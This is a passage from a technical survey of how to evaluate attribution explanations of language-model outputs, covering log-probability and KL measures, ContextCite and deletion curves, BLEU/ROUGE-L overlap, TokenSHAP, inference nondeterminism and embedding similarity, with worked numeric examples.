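The ratio depends only on the tokens that the model happened to write. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens it could have written. Let *P*_t be the model's distribution over its vocabulary at output position *t* under the full prompt, and *P*′_t the distribution under the ablated prompt, both after the same original output tokens *y*_{<t}. Then

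$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P'_t) = \sum_{v} P_t(v) \log \frac{P_t(v)}{P'_t(v)}$$

The divergence from the full prompt to the ablated one, KL(*P*_t ‖ *P*′_t), weights each token by its probability under the full prompt, so it mainly reflects what the ablation made less likely. The reverse direction, KL(*P*′_t ‖ *P*_t), mainly reflects what the ablation made more likely, such as a request for clarification. The two values usually differ. For example, if a two-word vocabulary has probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 before the ablation and 0.5 and 0.5 after it, the first direction gives 0.37 nats and the reverse gives 0.51. Unlike the Hellinger distance used in Soft-NC, the KL divergence has no upper limit.

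If the model samples many outputs from its unmodified distribution under the full prompt, their average log drop approaches the KL divergence, in the first direction, between its distributions over complete outputs. The log drop for one output is a single-sample estimate of that divergence, so it can be negative even though the divergence can't.

Papers use KL for different comparisons. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* tests a method called Context Length Probing, which takes the divergence over the vocabulary at each output step, as above. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* instead compares two distributions over the tokens that could fill one position in the *prompt*, before and after the model's reply is added to the context. This divergence was 12.15 for the final question mark in "When was the Cassini launched?", although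 the token's attribution score was close to zero. Given the reply "1997?", the model predicted "in" at that position, but the question mark itself had hardly affected the probability of the reply.

### The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Prompts often include whole documents, and then it makes more sense to score sentences than tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the prompt into a query *q* and a context *c*, and score each sentence of the context. Their first measure, the top-*k* log-probability drop, is *D* for the *k* highest-scoring sentences:

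$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(y \mid c, q) - \log p(y \mid c_{\setminus k}, q)$$

where *c*_{∖k} is the context without those sentences. This measure ignores every sentence below the cut. Their other measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses the scores of all the sentences to predict what happens when random sets of them are removed. For each random removal, the evaluator adds up the scores of the sentences that remain and rescores the original output. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, a correlation between rankings, of the sums with the actual probabilities.

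Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1. Keeping A and B gives a sum of 6, A and C gives 5, B and C gives 3, and C alone gives 1. Suppose the output's probabilities in these four cases are 0.30, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.01. The scores put the first two cases in the wrong order but rank the other two correctly, so the LDS is 0.8. The LDS depends only on ranks, so for a single output, taking logarithms or dividing by length doesn't change it.

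The LDS assumes that the effects of sentences add up, which they don't when two sentences state the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the assumption reasonable in many cases. In a response about the weather in Antarctica, drawn from a context of 98 sentences, two sentences had most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

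ContextCite fits a weighted sum to the results of random removals, pushing most weights to zero, and uses the weights as attribution scores. With only 32 removals per response, it matched or outperformed attention, gradients and the other baselines on three datasets. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, another small chat model.

These comparisons are partly circular. Leave-one-out scores each sentence by the log drop when that sentence alone is removed, so by definition no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. ContextCite's weights come from random removals like those used in the LDS test. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) argue in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that both measures favour methods built like them. These are some of their results on TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset. AttriBoT is a fast approximation of leave-one-out,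 TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long contexts, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations.

| Method | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen 3 8B | LDS, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.23 | 0.97 | 61.66 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.94 | 0.88 | 99.75 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.26 | 0.64 | 50.23 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.24 | 0.39 | 49.81 | 0.56 |

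On Qwen, AttriBoT is far ahead on the top-1 drop and slightly behind on the LDS, as the argument predicts. On Llama, ContextCite leads on both, so resembling a measure gives a method an advantage but doesn't guarantee that it scores best. Since no method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, AttriBoT's approximation must have missed the most important sentence fairly often on Llama.

The drops in the table are totals over the whole response. A drop of 99.75 nats means the response became about 10^43 times less probable. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the same name for a drop in the *average* log-likelihood, so its values are on a different scale. Removing the three segments that its own method ranked highest gave a drop of 0.917 on one dataset, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for random segments. If the average is per token and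 in nats, the geometric mean of the token probabilities fell to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.90 of its original value, respectively.

### Removing tokens in order of importance

The top-*k* drop depends on the choice of *k*. A perturbation curve avoids that choice by removing the tokens in stages, from the highest score to the lowest, and rescoring the output after each stage. In a deletion test, a good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a small area under it is better. An insertion test starts from the fully ablated prompt and restores the tokens in the same order, so a large area is better. Some evaluators report the area over the deletion curve (AOPC) instead, which is the average fall over all the stages:

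$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} (f_0 - f_k)$$

where *f*_k is the output's probability, or its length-normalised version, after stage *k*. Higher is better here.

These areas also depend on the model. Take two models whose outputs have the following values of *f* as an evaluator removes the prompt in three stages:

| Share of prompt removed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
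| One third | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Two thirds | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The AOPC is 0.30 for model A and 0.06 for model B, which suggests that A's explanation is five times as good. But in both cases the first third of the prompt accounts for 60 per cent of the total fall. Model B simply needs its prompt less, perhaps because it would have written much the same text anyway. Scaling each curve so that it runs from 1 for the full prompt to 0 for the empty one removes this difference:

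$$r_k = \frac{f_k - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}$$

Both curves become 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0, with an area under the curve of 0.37. The scaling discards the useful fact that model B hardly depended on the prompt, and it magnifies small fluctuations if *f*₀ and *f*_K are almost equal. Scores from different models are still not fully comparable, because a good explanation can bring the curve down at once if the output depends on a single word, but no order of removal can do much better than a straight line if it depends equally on 20 words.

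In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use scaled curves for models that answer questions about images. They have the model write out its reasoning and an answer, then keep this text fixed. In up to 20 stages, they blur the highest-ranked patches of the image and replace the highest-ranked words of the question with padding tokens. After each stage, they compute the length-normalised likelihood of the fixed text. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions, their method VTRACE had a deletion area of 0.180 and an insertion area of 0.581. The next best method, FlashTrace, had 0.204 and 0.554, and ReAGent had 0.325 and 0.371.

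ReAGent did little better than chance on this dataset, despite its low deletion area of 0.325. With a random order, removing 30 per cent of the input is equivalent to restoring 70 per cent of it, so deletion and insertion should give about the same area. ReAGent's two areas differ by only 0.046, compared with 0.401 for VTRACE. ReAGent's deletion area was low mainly because removing almost any part of the input made the output much less likely. Yuan and colleagues also force the deletion curve never to rise and the insertion curve never to fall, which would create a small difference between the two areas even for a random order.

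VTRACE has an advantage in this test because it rescales its scores for image patches and words according to how far the log-probability falls when all the patches, all the words or both are masked, which is nearly what the test measures. The advantage seems small. Without the rescaling, the average deletion area rose from 0.187 to 0.200 and the insertion area fell from 0.610 to 0.602. Most of VTRACE's lead comes from following influence through the model's reasoning text. Without that step, the deletion and insertion areas were 0.273 and 0.470.

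### Tracing influence through the output

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* builds on the same idea. Suppose a model solves a word problem by writing an intermediate sum and then the answer. The sum depends half on sentence 1 of the prompt and half on sentence 2. The answer depends 80 per cent on the sum and 20 per cent on sentence 3. A method that records only direct influence on the answer gives sentence 3 a score of 0.2 and the other two 0. The paper's graph method, CAGE, splits the sum's 0.8 equally between sentences 1 and 2, so the three sentences get 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

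To do this for a whole text, CAGE collects the direct influence of every earlier sentence on every later one in a matrix *A*, sets negative values to zero and makes the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. The total influence along all paths is then

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward. Dropping the negative values keeps the totals stable, but a sentence that made the answer less likely disappears from the explanation.

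These are the deletion areas on MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that need several steps, with end-of-sequence tokens as the filler. Lower is better.

| Method for direct influence | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
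| Context Length Probing | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, which covered three datasets and two versions of the deletion measure. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 for Context Length Probing on a fact-listing task. The main results also include no insertion test or random order, so we can't tell how much of each area comes from damage to the prompt. Still, the consistency is good evidence that methods that measure only direct influence miss something.

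### Information that comes back

Rescoring the original output can understate the effect of removing a word from the prompt. When the evaluator removes "doctor" from the prompt and rescores "The doctor was tired", the model still has "The doctor" in its context when it predicts "was". As a result, "was" and "tired" lose hardly any probability. If the model had written freely from "Write a story about a and his", it would probably have chosen a different second word, and everything after it could have been different too.

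The ratio for the whole sequence is still correct, because the chain rule requires each token to be conditioned on the ones before it. The problem appears when the evaluator averages over tokens or scores a later passage separately. If the log-probability of the first "doctor" in a 200-token story falls by 2.08 nats and no other token changes, the ratio for the whole story is 0.125, but the length-normalised ratio is 0.99. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the prompt words made almost no difference, when they may have determined the subject of the story.

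For a passage running from token *i* to token *j*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability

$$p(y_i, \dots, y_j \mid c, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

which supplies the whole response so far. If the story's tenth sentence mentions the doctor again, the drop for that sentence will be close to zero. That is a fair measure of direct influence, since the model no longer needed the prompt to write the word. It says little about total influence, which includes everything the prompt did by way of the first nine sentences.

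In the CAGE experiments, researchers added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic word problems and tried to explain only the final answer, leaving the model's working in place. They counted a relevant prompt sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between half and one and a half times an equal share. Removing one sentence at a time covered 19 to 26 per cent of the relevant sentences, depending on the model. When CAGE traced the influence back through the working, coverage was 42 to 44 per cent. In Yuan and colleagues' example of a picture of an officer, direct attribution ranked the officer's cap 164th among 176 image patches, because the cap's influence passed through words in the reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". With all paths included, the cap ranked second.

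The model can also recover removed information from its training. Trinh and colleagues describe a user who supplies a page of documentation stating that a function works in version 1 of a software library. If the model already knows this, removing the page barely changes the answer, so the page gets a low score even though it supports the answer. To test the effect, they fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents and compared attributions before and after. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the output's log-probability, fell. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

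Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But a model that has learned the material depends less on the passage, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. It is harder to evaluate a model that took the answer from the passage but would have produced it from memory if the passage had been missing. Removing the passage can't distinguish this model from one that didn't use the passage, because the output is the same in both cases.

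### What a lower probability leaves open

Logarithms give great weight to tokens that were already unlikely. A token that falls from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds 6.9 nats to the drop, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.01 adds 4.5. An unusual name or an odd piece of formatting may therefore count for more than the word that answers the question. An evaluator can check for this by looking at each token's drop before adding them up. In the four-token opening, the table shows that most of the score comes from the word "doctor".

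The drop also doesn't show where the lost probability went. "The doctor was tired" would get the same ratio of 0.0825 whether the most likely output was now "The physician was tired" or a question about what the user meant. The KL divergence includes all the alternatives at each step, but it treats "physician" and "doctor" as different tokens, so it doesn't distinguish a synonym from a change of subject.

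A drop in the original output's probability doesn't always change the output. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token, and the probability of its one-word answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.58, but the answer stays the same. If there are only two possible answers and the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the ratio is 0.96 and the answer changes.

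For questions with a correct answer, the evaluator can measure accuracy instead. Trinh and colleagues compare a model's accuracy with the full context, with no context, with only the top-ranked segments, and with everything except those segments. On their cybersecurity questions, TracLLM's top-ranked segment alone gave Llama 3 8B half of the accuracy gain it got from the full context, and leaving that segment out removed three quarters of the gain. For ContextCite, both figures were 38 per cent. On TyDi QA, with the same model, ContextCite had much larger top-1 drops than TracLLM. The datasets differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but TracLLM also had the best combined accuracy score in seven of the nine settings Trinh and colleagues tried, and it never had the largest top-1 drop in the main results.

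### Models that hide their probabilities

Rescoring is impossible if the model's owner doesn't provide token probabilities. The Claude and GPT-5 model families provide none, while some GPT-4 and Gemini models return them for a few of the most likely tokens, according to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator might instead rescore the output with an open model and hope that it reacts to the prompt the same way. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether it does, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

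One study used tasks with a fixed set of answers, mainly the yes/no questions of BoolQ. For each question, it computed the log-odds, log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no), which requires the probabilities of only two tokens. It then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the log-odds are 1.39. If removing a sentence changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.41, and the sentence's attribution is the difference, 0.98.

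For each pair of models, they calculated *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median was 0.718 for the log-odds ("prediction fidelity") and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences ("attribution fidelity"). Shuffled attributions gave 0.175, so chance doesn't explain the second figure, and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so measurement noise doesn't either. Two models can therefore give similar answers with similar confidence and still depend on different sentences. When they removed single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168.

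The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 exaggerates the difference between predictions and attributions. Any two competent models will lean toward "yes" when the answer is yes and "no" when it is no, and this alone raises the prediction figure. When the correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. On the "no" questions, attributions were slightly ahead, at 0.429 to 0.407. Attributions had a large lead on questions that both models got right, but this restriction also narrows the range of predictions and so lowers their correlation. Attribution fidelity stays at roughly 0.43 to 0.56 throughout, which is too low to treat one model as a stand-in for another without checking.

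The results depend heavily on the surrogate and the prompt. Two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama reached an attribution fidelity of 0.826. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single passage sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for picking a sentence by word overlap and 29 per cent for chance. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right 47 per cent of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not help distinguish the two groups of prompts.

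Comparing attention weights doesn't avoid the problem. The attention each sentence received was closely correlated across open models, with a median *r*² of 0.904, but a model's attention explained almost none of the variation in how removing those sentences affected other models (0.002).

All of these figures come from tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". A story about a doctor has no such list to compare, and many of its words would be missing from the few probabilities that a commercial service returns.

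## Word overlap between the original and the new output

An evaluator who can't see a model's token probabilities can still delete the words that an explanation marks as important, such as "doctor" and "patient", let the model write a new story and count the words it shares with the original. The usual measures are BLEU and ROUGE-L. Researchers in translation and summarisation use them to compare a system's text with one that a person wrote, so a high score means that the system came close to a correct answer. In a removal test, the reference text is the model's own original output. A low score counts as evidence for the explanation, because the model wrote something different without the explanatory tokens.

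### How BLEU and ROUGE-L work

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. Its main ingredient is precision, the share of n-grams in the new output *y*′ that also occur in the original *y*:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count}_{y'}(g),\ \text{count}_{y}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{y'}(g)}$$

The sums run over the distinct n-grams *g* in the new output. The minimum clips the count, so an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the original. If the original is "The doctor saved the patient" and the new output is "the the the the the", two of the five words match and *p*₁ is 0.4. Without clipping, *p*₁ would be 1.

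Precision alone would favour very short outputs. For example, the two-word output "the patient" has perfect precision against the same original. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which depends on the length *c* of the new output and the length *r* of the original:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

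*N* is usually 4, which gives BLEU-4. For a new output half as long as the original, the penalty is *e*⁻¹, or 0.37.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it has *L* words, then

$$P = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In ROUGE-L, precision *P* is the share of the new output that the longest common subsequence covers, and recall *R* is the share of the original. F1 combines the two. Swapping the texts leaves F1 unchanged but can change BLEU. For example, if the new output repeats a 100-word original and adds 100 words that match nothing, BLEU-4 is about 0.50. After a swap, the new output is just the first half of a 200-word original. Every n-gram then matches, but the brevity penalty lowers BLEU-4 to 0.37. ROUGE-L F1 is 0.67 in both cases.

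### A paraphrase and a reversal

Suppose the original output is "The doctor saved the patient". Removing one pair of words from the prompt gives "The physician rescued the patient", and removing another pair gives "The patient saved the doctor". Most readers would consider the role reversal the larger change. The scores below ignore capitalization, and a lower score means a larger change.

| Measure | "The physician rescued the patient" | "The patient saved the doctor" |
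|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Single words that match | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Two-word sequences that match | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Three-word sequences that match | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 with halving | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| BLEU-4 with add-one smoothing | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The longest common subsequence is "the … the patient" for the paraphrase and "the … saved the" for the reversal. Both have three words, so ROUGE-L can't distinguish the two outputs. Counting shared word pairs wrongly ranks the reversal closer to the original, because it keeps three pairs and the paraphrase keeps only one. An evaluator who relied on this count would wrongly conclude that the words whose removal produced the paraphrase mattered more than the words whose removal produced the reversal.

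BLEU-4 is zero for both because it multiplies the four precisions, and at least one of them is zero. This happens often with short outputs. Smoothing replaces the zeros with small values. *mteval v13a*, a scoring script for machine translation, smooths the scores of individual segments by default, with an option to turn this off. One common method, halving, replaces the first zero count with a half and the next with a quarter. Another adds one to the matches and the total for each n-gram length above one. The paraphrase scores 0, 0.24 or 0.38 depending only on this choice.

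Capitalization also affects the score. If "The" and "the" count as different words, the reversal keeps only one of its four pairs, "saved the", and scores the same as the paraphrase. Punctuation has similar effects, since a program that splits text only at spaces treats "patient" and "patient." as different words.

Two papers' BLEU scores are therefore comparable only if the settings match. Chang and colleagues' definition of BLEU includes clipping and an adjustment for short texts but not the maximum n-gram length. Their BLEU scores are higher than their ROUGE-L F1 scores for every method, model and dataset. With random removal on general instructions, for instance, LLaMA-2 had a BLEU of 0.601 and an F1 of 0.522. BLEU-4 is usually lower than ROUGE-L, because an unbroken run of four words is harder to match than a subsequence with gaps. Perhaps their version counted mostly single words, which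 would make it less sensitive to word order.

Some versions of ROUGE count synonyms as matches, so with a suitable synonym list the paraphrase would match completely. Embedding similarity handles paraphrases more generally.

### Word counts and TokenSHAP

Word-count vectors ignore word order. Each text becomes a vector that records how often each word in the vocabulary occurs, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine between their vectors. The original sentence and its reversal contain the same words, so their cosine is 1, as if the removal had changed nothing. The cosine between the original and the paraphrase is 0.71, mostly because "the" occurs twice in both texts.

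TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) reduces the influence of such common words. It multiplies the count of word *w* in text *d* by a weight that depends on how many of the *M* texts in a collection contain the word:

$$\text{tf-idf}(w, d) = \text{count}_d(w) \cdot \log \frac{M}{\text{df}(w)}$$

In a large collection of English texts, "the" gets a weight near zero. If the other words all had the same weight, the paraphrase would score about 0.33. But if the collection contains only the three example sentences, "patient" also occurs in every text and gets a weight of zero, and the score drops to 0. The similarity score of two outputs therefore depends on which other texts are in the collection.

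Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, use this cosine to produce an explanation. Their method approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's result among its members according to what each adds to every possible team. Here the members are the words of the prompt. For the doctor prompt it works as follows:

1. The model answers the full prompt once.
2. It answers nine shorter prompts, each with one word missing, and a random sample of the other possible combinations of words. Nine words have 511 combinations, not counting the empty one.
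3. TokenSHAP computes the TF-IDF cosine between each of these answers and the answer to the full prompt.
4. The score of a word is the average cosine for prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that don't. A final step normalises the scores.

If the average similarity is 0.50 with "doctor" and 0.35 without it, "doctor" scores 0.15 before normalisation. This isn't quite a Shapley value, which gives each prompt length equal weight. A plain average gives more weight to middle lengths, because about half of all combinations keep four or five of the nine words. Without random combinations, TokenSHAP ranks words by the effect of removing each one alone. It can then underrate both "doctor" and "patient", because removing one may change the output little while the other remains.

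To evaluate TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into instructions and checked whether these words got lower scores than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 suggests a small sample or a bias in the comparison, which makes TokenSHAP's advantage hard to judge. The test also works only if inserted words hardly affect the output. An inserted "volcano" in the doctor prompt could easily end up in the story, and a faithful explanation would then give it a high score.

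Their other experiment compared the estimates from random samples with values from all combinations, which measures sampling error. They did not, in either experiment, remove the top-ranked words and measure the change in the output, although the abstract claims better faithfulness than existing baselines.

Every TokenSHAP score also depends on a single answer to the full prompt. If the model answered that prompt again, it might write something different, and all the scores would change.

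### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, two runs can diverge quickly. If they choose the same token with probability 0.95 at each step, the chance that they still agree after 50 tokens is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. After the first difference, each run continues from its own text. A story that opens with "The doctor" and one that opens with "Dr. Patel" may have the same subject but few words in common.

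Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between outputs. This is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. For the last column, Nicholson varied the prompt with synonyms and small rewordings that kept its meaning.

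| Model and temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 0 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o mini, 0.7 | 0.518 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 0.966 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 0.471 | 0.403 |

With a reworded prompt, GPT-4o mini's word overlap at temperature 0.7 was 0.440, which is 0.560 short of full overlap. The rewording does not account for all of that gap, because overlap was 0.482 short even when the prompt stayed the same. These figures are rough. Nicholson excluded refusals and reports fixed random seeds for Llama, which would normally make repeated runs identical.

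At temperature 0 the outputs still varied a little. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, points out that commercial services aren't deterministic at this setting either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. The lab concludes that the outputs vary mainly because server load changes, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, it got 80 different outputs (msuiche, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*). All of them were the same for the first 102 tokens.

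Rounding affects the text when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found a case in which two greedy runs continued with different words. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91, while the other gave "know" 46.64 and "have" 46.65. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation hardly affects probabilities close to 0 or 1 but matters for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The probabilities of a story's first words often fall in this range because many openings are plausible.

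Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the length of a reasoning model's answers to competition mathematics problems had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across the combinations. The figure was 211 tokens for an ordinary chat model from the Qwen family, though the reasoning model had a length limit 16 times as high. With 32-bit numbers, both figures fell to zero. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the same experiments as showing that reasoning models diverge within about 100 tokens on practically every problem.

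Evaluators who run a model themselves can avoid most of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the SGLang inference software that gives repeatable outputs, even at temperatures above 0 if the user sets a seed. The mode slows generation by about 34 per cent on average. Users of hosted models have less control. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, notes that some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users can't set GPT-5's temperature.

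Even when outputs are repeatable, a trivial edit to the prompt can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and so lead to a different story. Repeated runs of the full prompt would not reveal this effect, because their outputs would be identical. The evaluator would have to remove random tokens from the prompt to measure how much an unimportant edit changes the text.

### Subtracting the variation

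Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, argue that comparing one output from each prompt can't separate the effect of an edit from chance. They generate *k* outputs from the original prompt and *k* from the edited one. A simple version of this control uses two averages of a similarity measure *s*, such as ROUGE-L F1:

$$S_0 = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j), \qquad S_1 = \frac{1}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} s(y_i, y'_j)$$

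*S*₀ measures how similar the outputs from the full prompt are to one another, and *S*₁ measures how similar they are to the outputs from the ablated prompt. The difference *S*₀ − *S*₁ is the change beyond ordinary variation.

Suppose *S*₀ is 0.55 for the doctor prompt, and *S*₁ is 0.30 after removing "doctor" and "patient" and 0.48 after removing two random words. Without the correction, the changes are 0.70 and 0.52, so the explanatory tokens seem only slightly more important than random ones. After subtracting the ordinary variation of 0.45, the changes are 0.25 and 0.07. The gap is 0.18 either way, so the correction doesn't affect which removal has the larger effect on this prompt, but it does show that removing the random words had little effect.

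Rauba and colleagues compare the full sets of similarities instead of their averages, and check whether chance could explain the difference. They pool the 2*k* outputs, repeatedly divide them at random into two groups of *k*, and recompute the difference each time. If *b* of the *B* random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*). They shuffle the outputs rather than the similarities because similarities that involve the same output are correlated. Their experiments use embeddings, but the procedure works with any similarity function.

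Three outputs per prompt are barely enough for this test. Six outputs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value can't reliably fall much below 0.05. With many outputs, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator still needs the random baseline to judge its size.

*LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, provides the two measurements needed for this control in separate modes. One mode runs the same prompt three to twenty times and reports how much the outputs differ. Another makes small changes to the prompt, such as adding "please", and ranks the variants by how many words their outputs share with the original output. Without the results of the repeated runs, a user can't tell whether a variant ranks low because of the change or because of random variation between runs.

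Ordinary variation between runs may account for much of the change that Chang and colleagues found after random removals. When they masked three random tokens in mental health questions, LLaMA-2's original replies became only about 4 per cent less likely on average (a probability ratio of 0.958), yet the ROUGE-L F1 between the old and new replies was 0.615. Repeated runs of the full prompts would show how much of the 0.385 shortfall from a perfect score occurs without masking.

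### Length, stock phrases and refusals

A change in length lowers the overlap even when the content stays the same. In one *LLMbench* example, the same prompt produced 456 words at temperature 0 and 382 at temperature 2. If the longer text were the original and every n-gram of the shorter one matched it, the brevity penalty would still reduce BLEU to 0.82. Cutting both texts to the same length avoids the penalty but leaves their endings out of the comparison.

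Chat models also add stock phrases, such as an offer to make changes at the end of a story. If the same 20 words of stock phrases appear in the same places in two 100-word replies, ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.2 even when the stories share no words. The phrases raise both *S*₀ and *S*₁, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the distortion, but the measured effect is still about a fifth too small. Deleting the phrases before scoring is simpler.

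Refusals can distort the results far more, because a model that declines to answer a garbled prompt shares almost no words with its original story. But a refusal can also be a real effect of the missing words. Removing "fictional" from a request for a crime story might make the model refuse because the request now seems to be about a real crime. Overlap would be low in both cases, so an evaluator has to read the refusals or at least count them separately. Excluding them, as Nicholson did, is reasonable when measuring ordinary variation, but in a removal test it could discard the largest effects.

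Word overlap can also be misleadingly high when the original output is a refusal. Models tend to refuse in standard wording, so a refusal for a different reason can overlap almost perfectly with the original. A developer who wants to know which phrase triggered a refusal would do better to remove each phrase in turn and record how often the model still refuses.

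## Semantic similarity between the original and the new output

By a count of shared word pairs, "The patient saved the doctor" is closer to "The doctor saved the patient" than "The physician rescued the patient" is. Semantic similarity measures are meant to avoid this problem by using a second model to compare the meanings of the two outputs. However, the score then also depends on the second model, whose errors an evaluator can easily mistake for effects of the ablation.

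### Turning a text into a vector

The usual measure is the cosine between two sentence embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, start from BERT, which gives each token a vector **h**ᵢ that depends on the surrounding words. The embedding of a text *y* with *n* tokens is the average of these vectors:

$$e(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{h}_i, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

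The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

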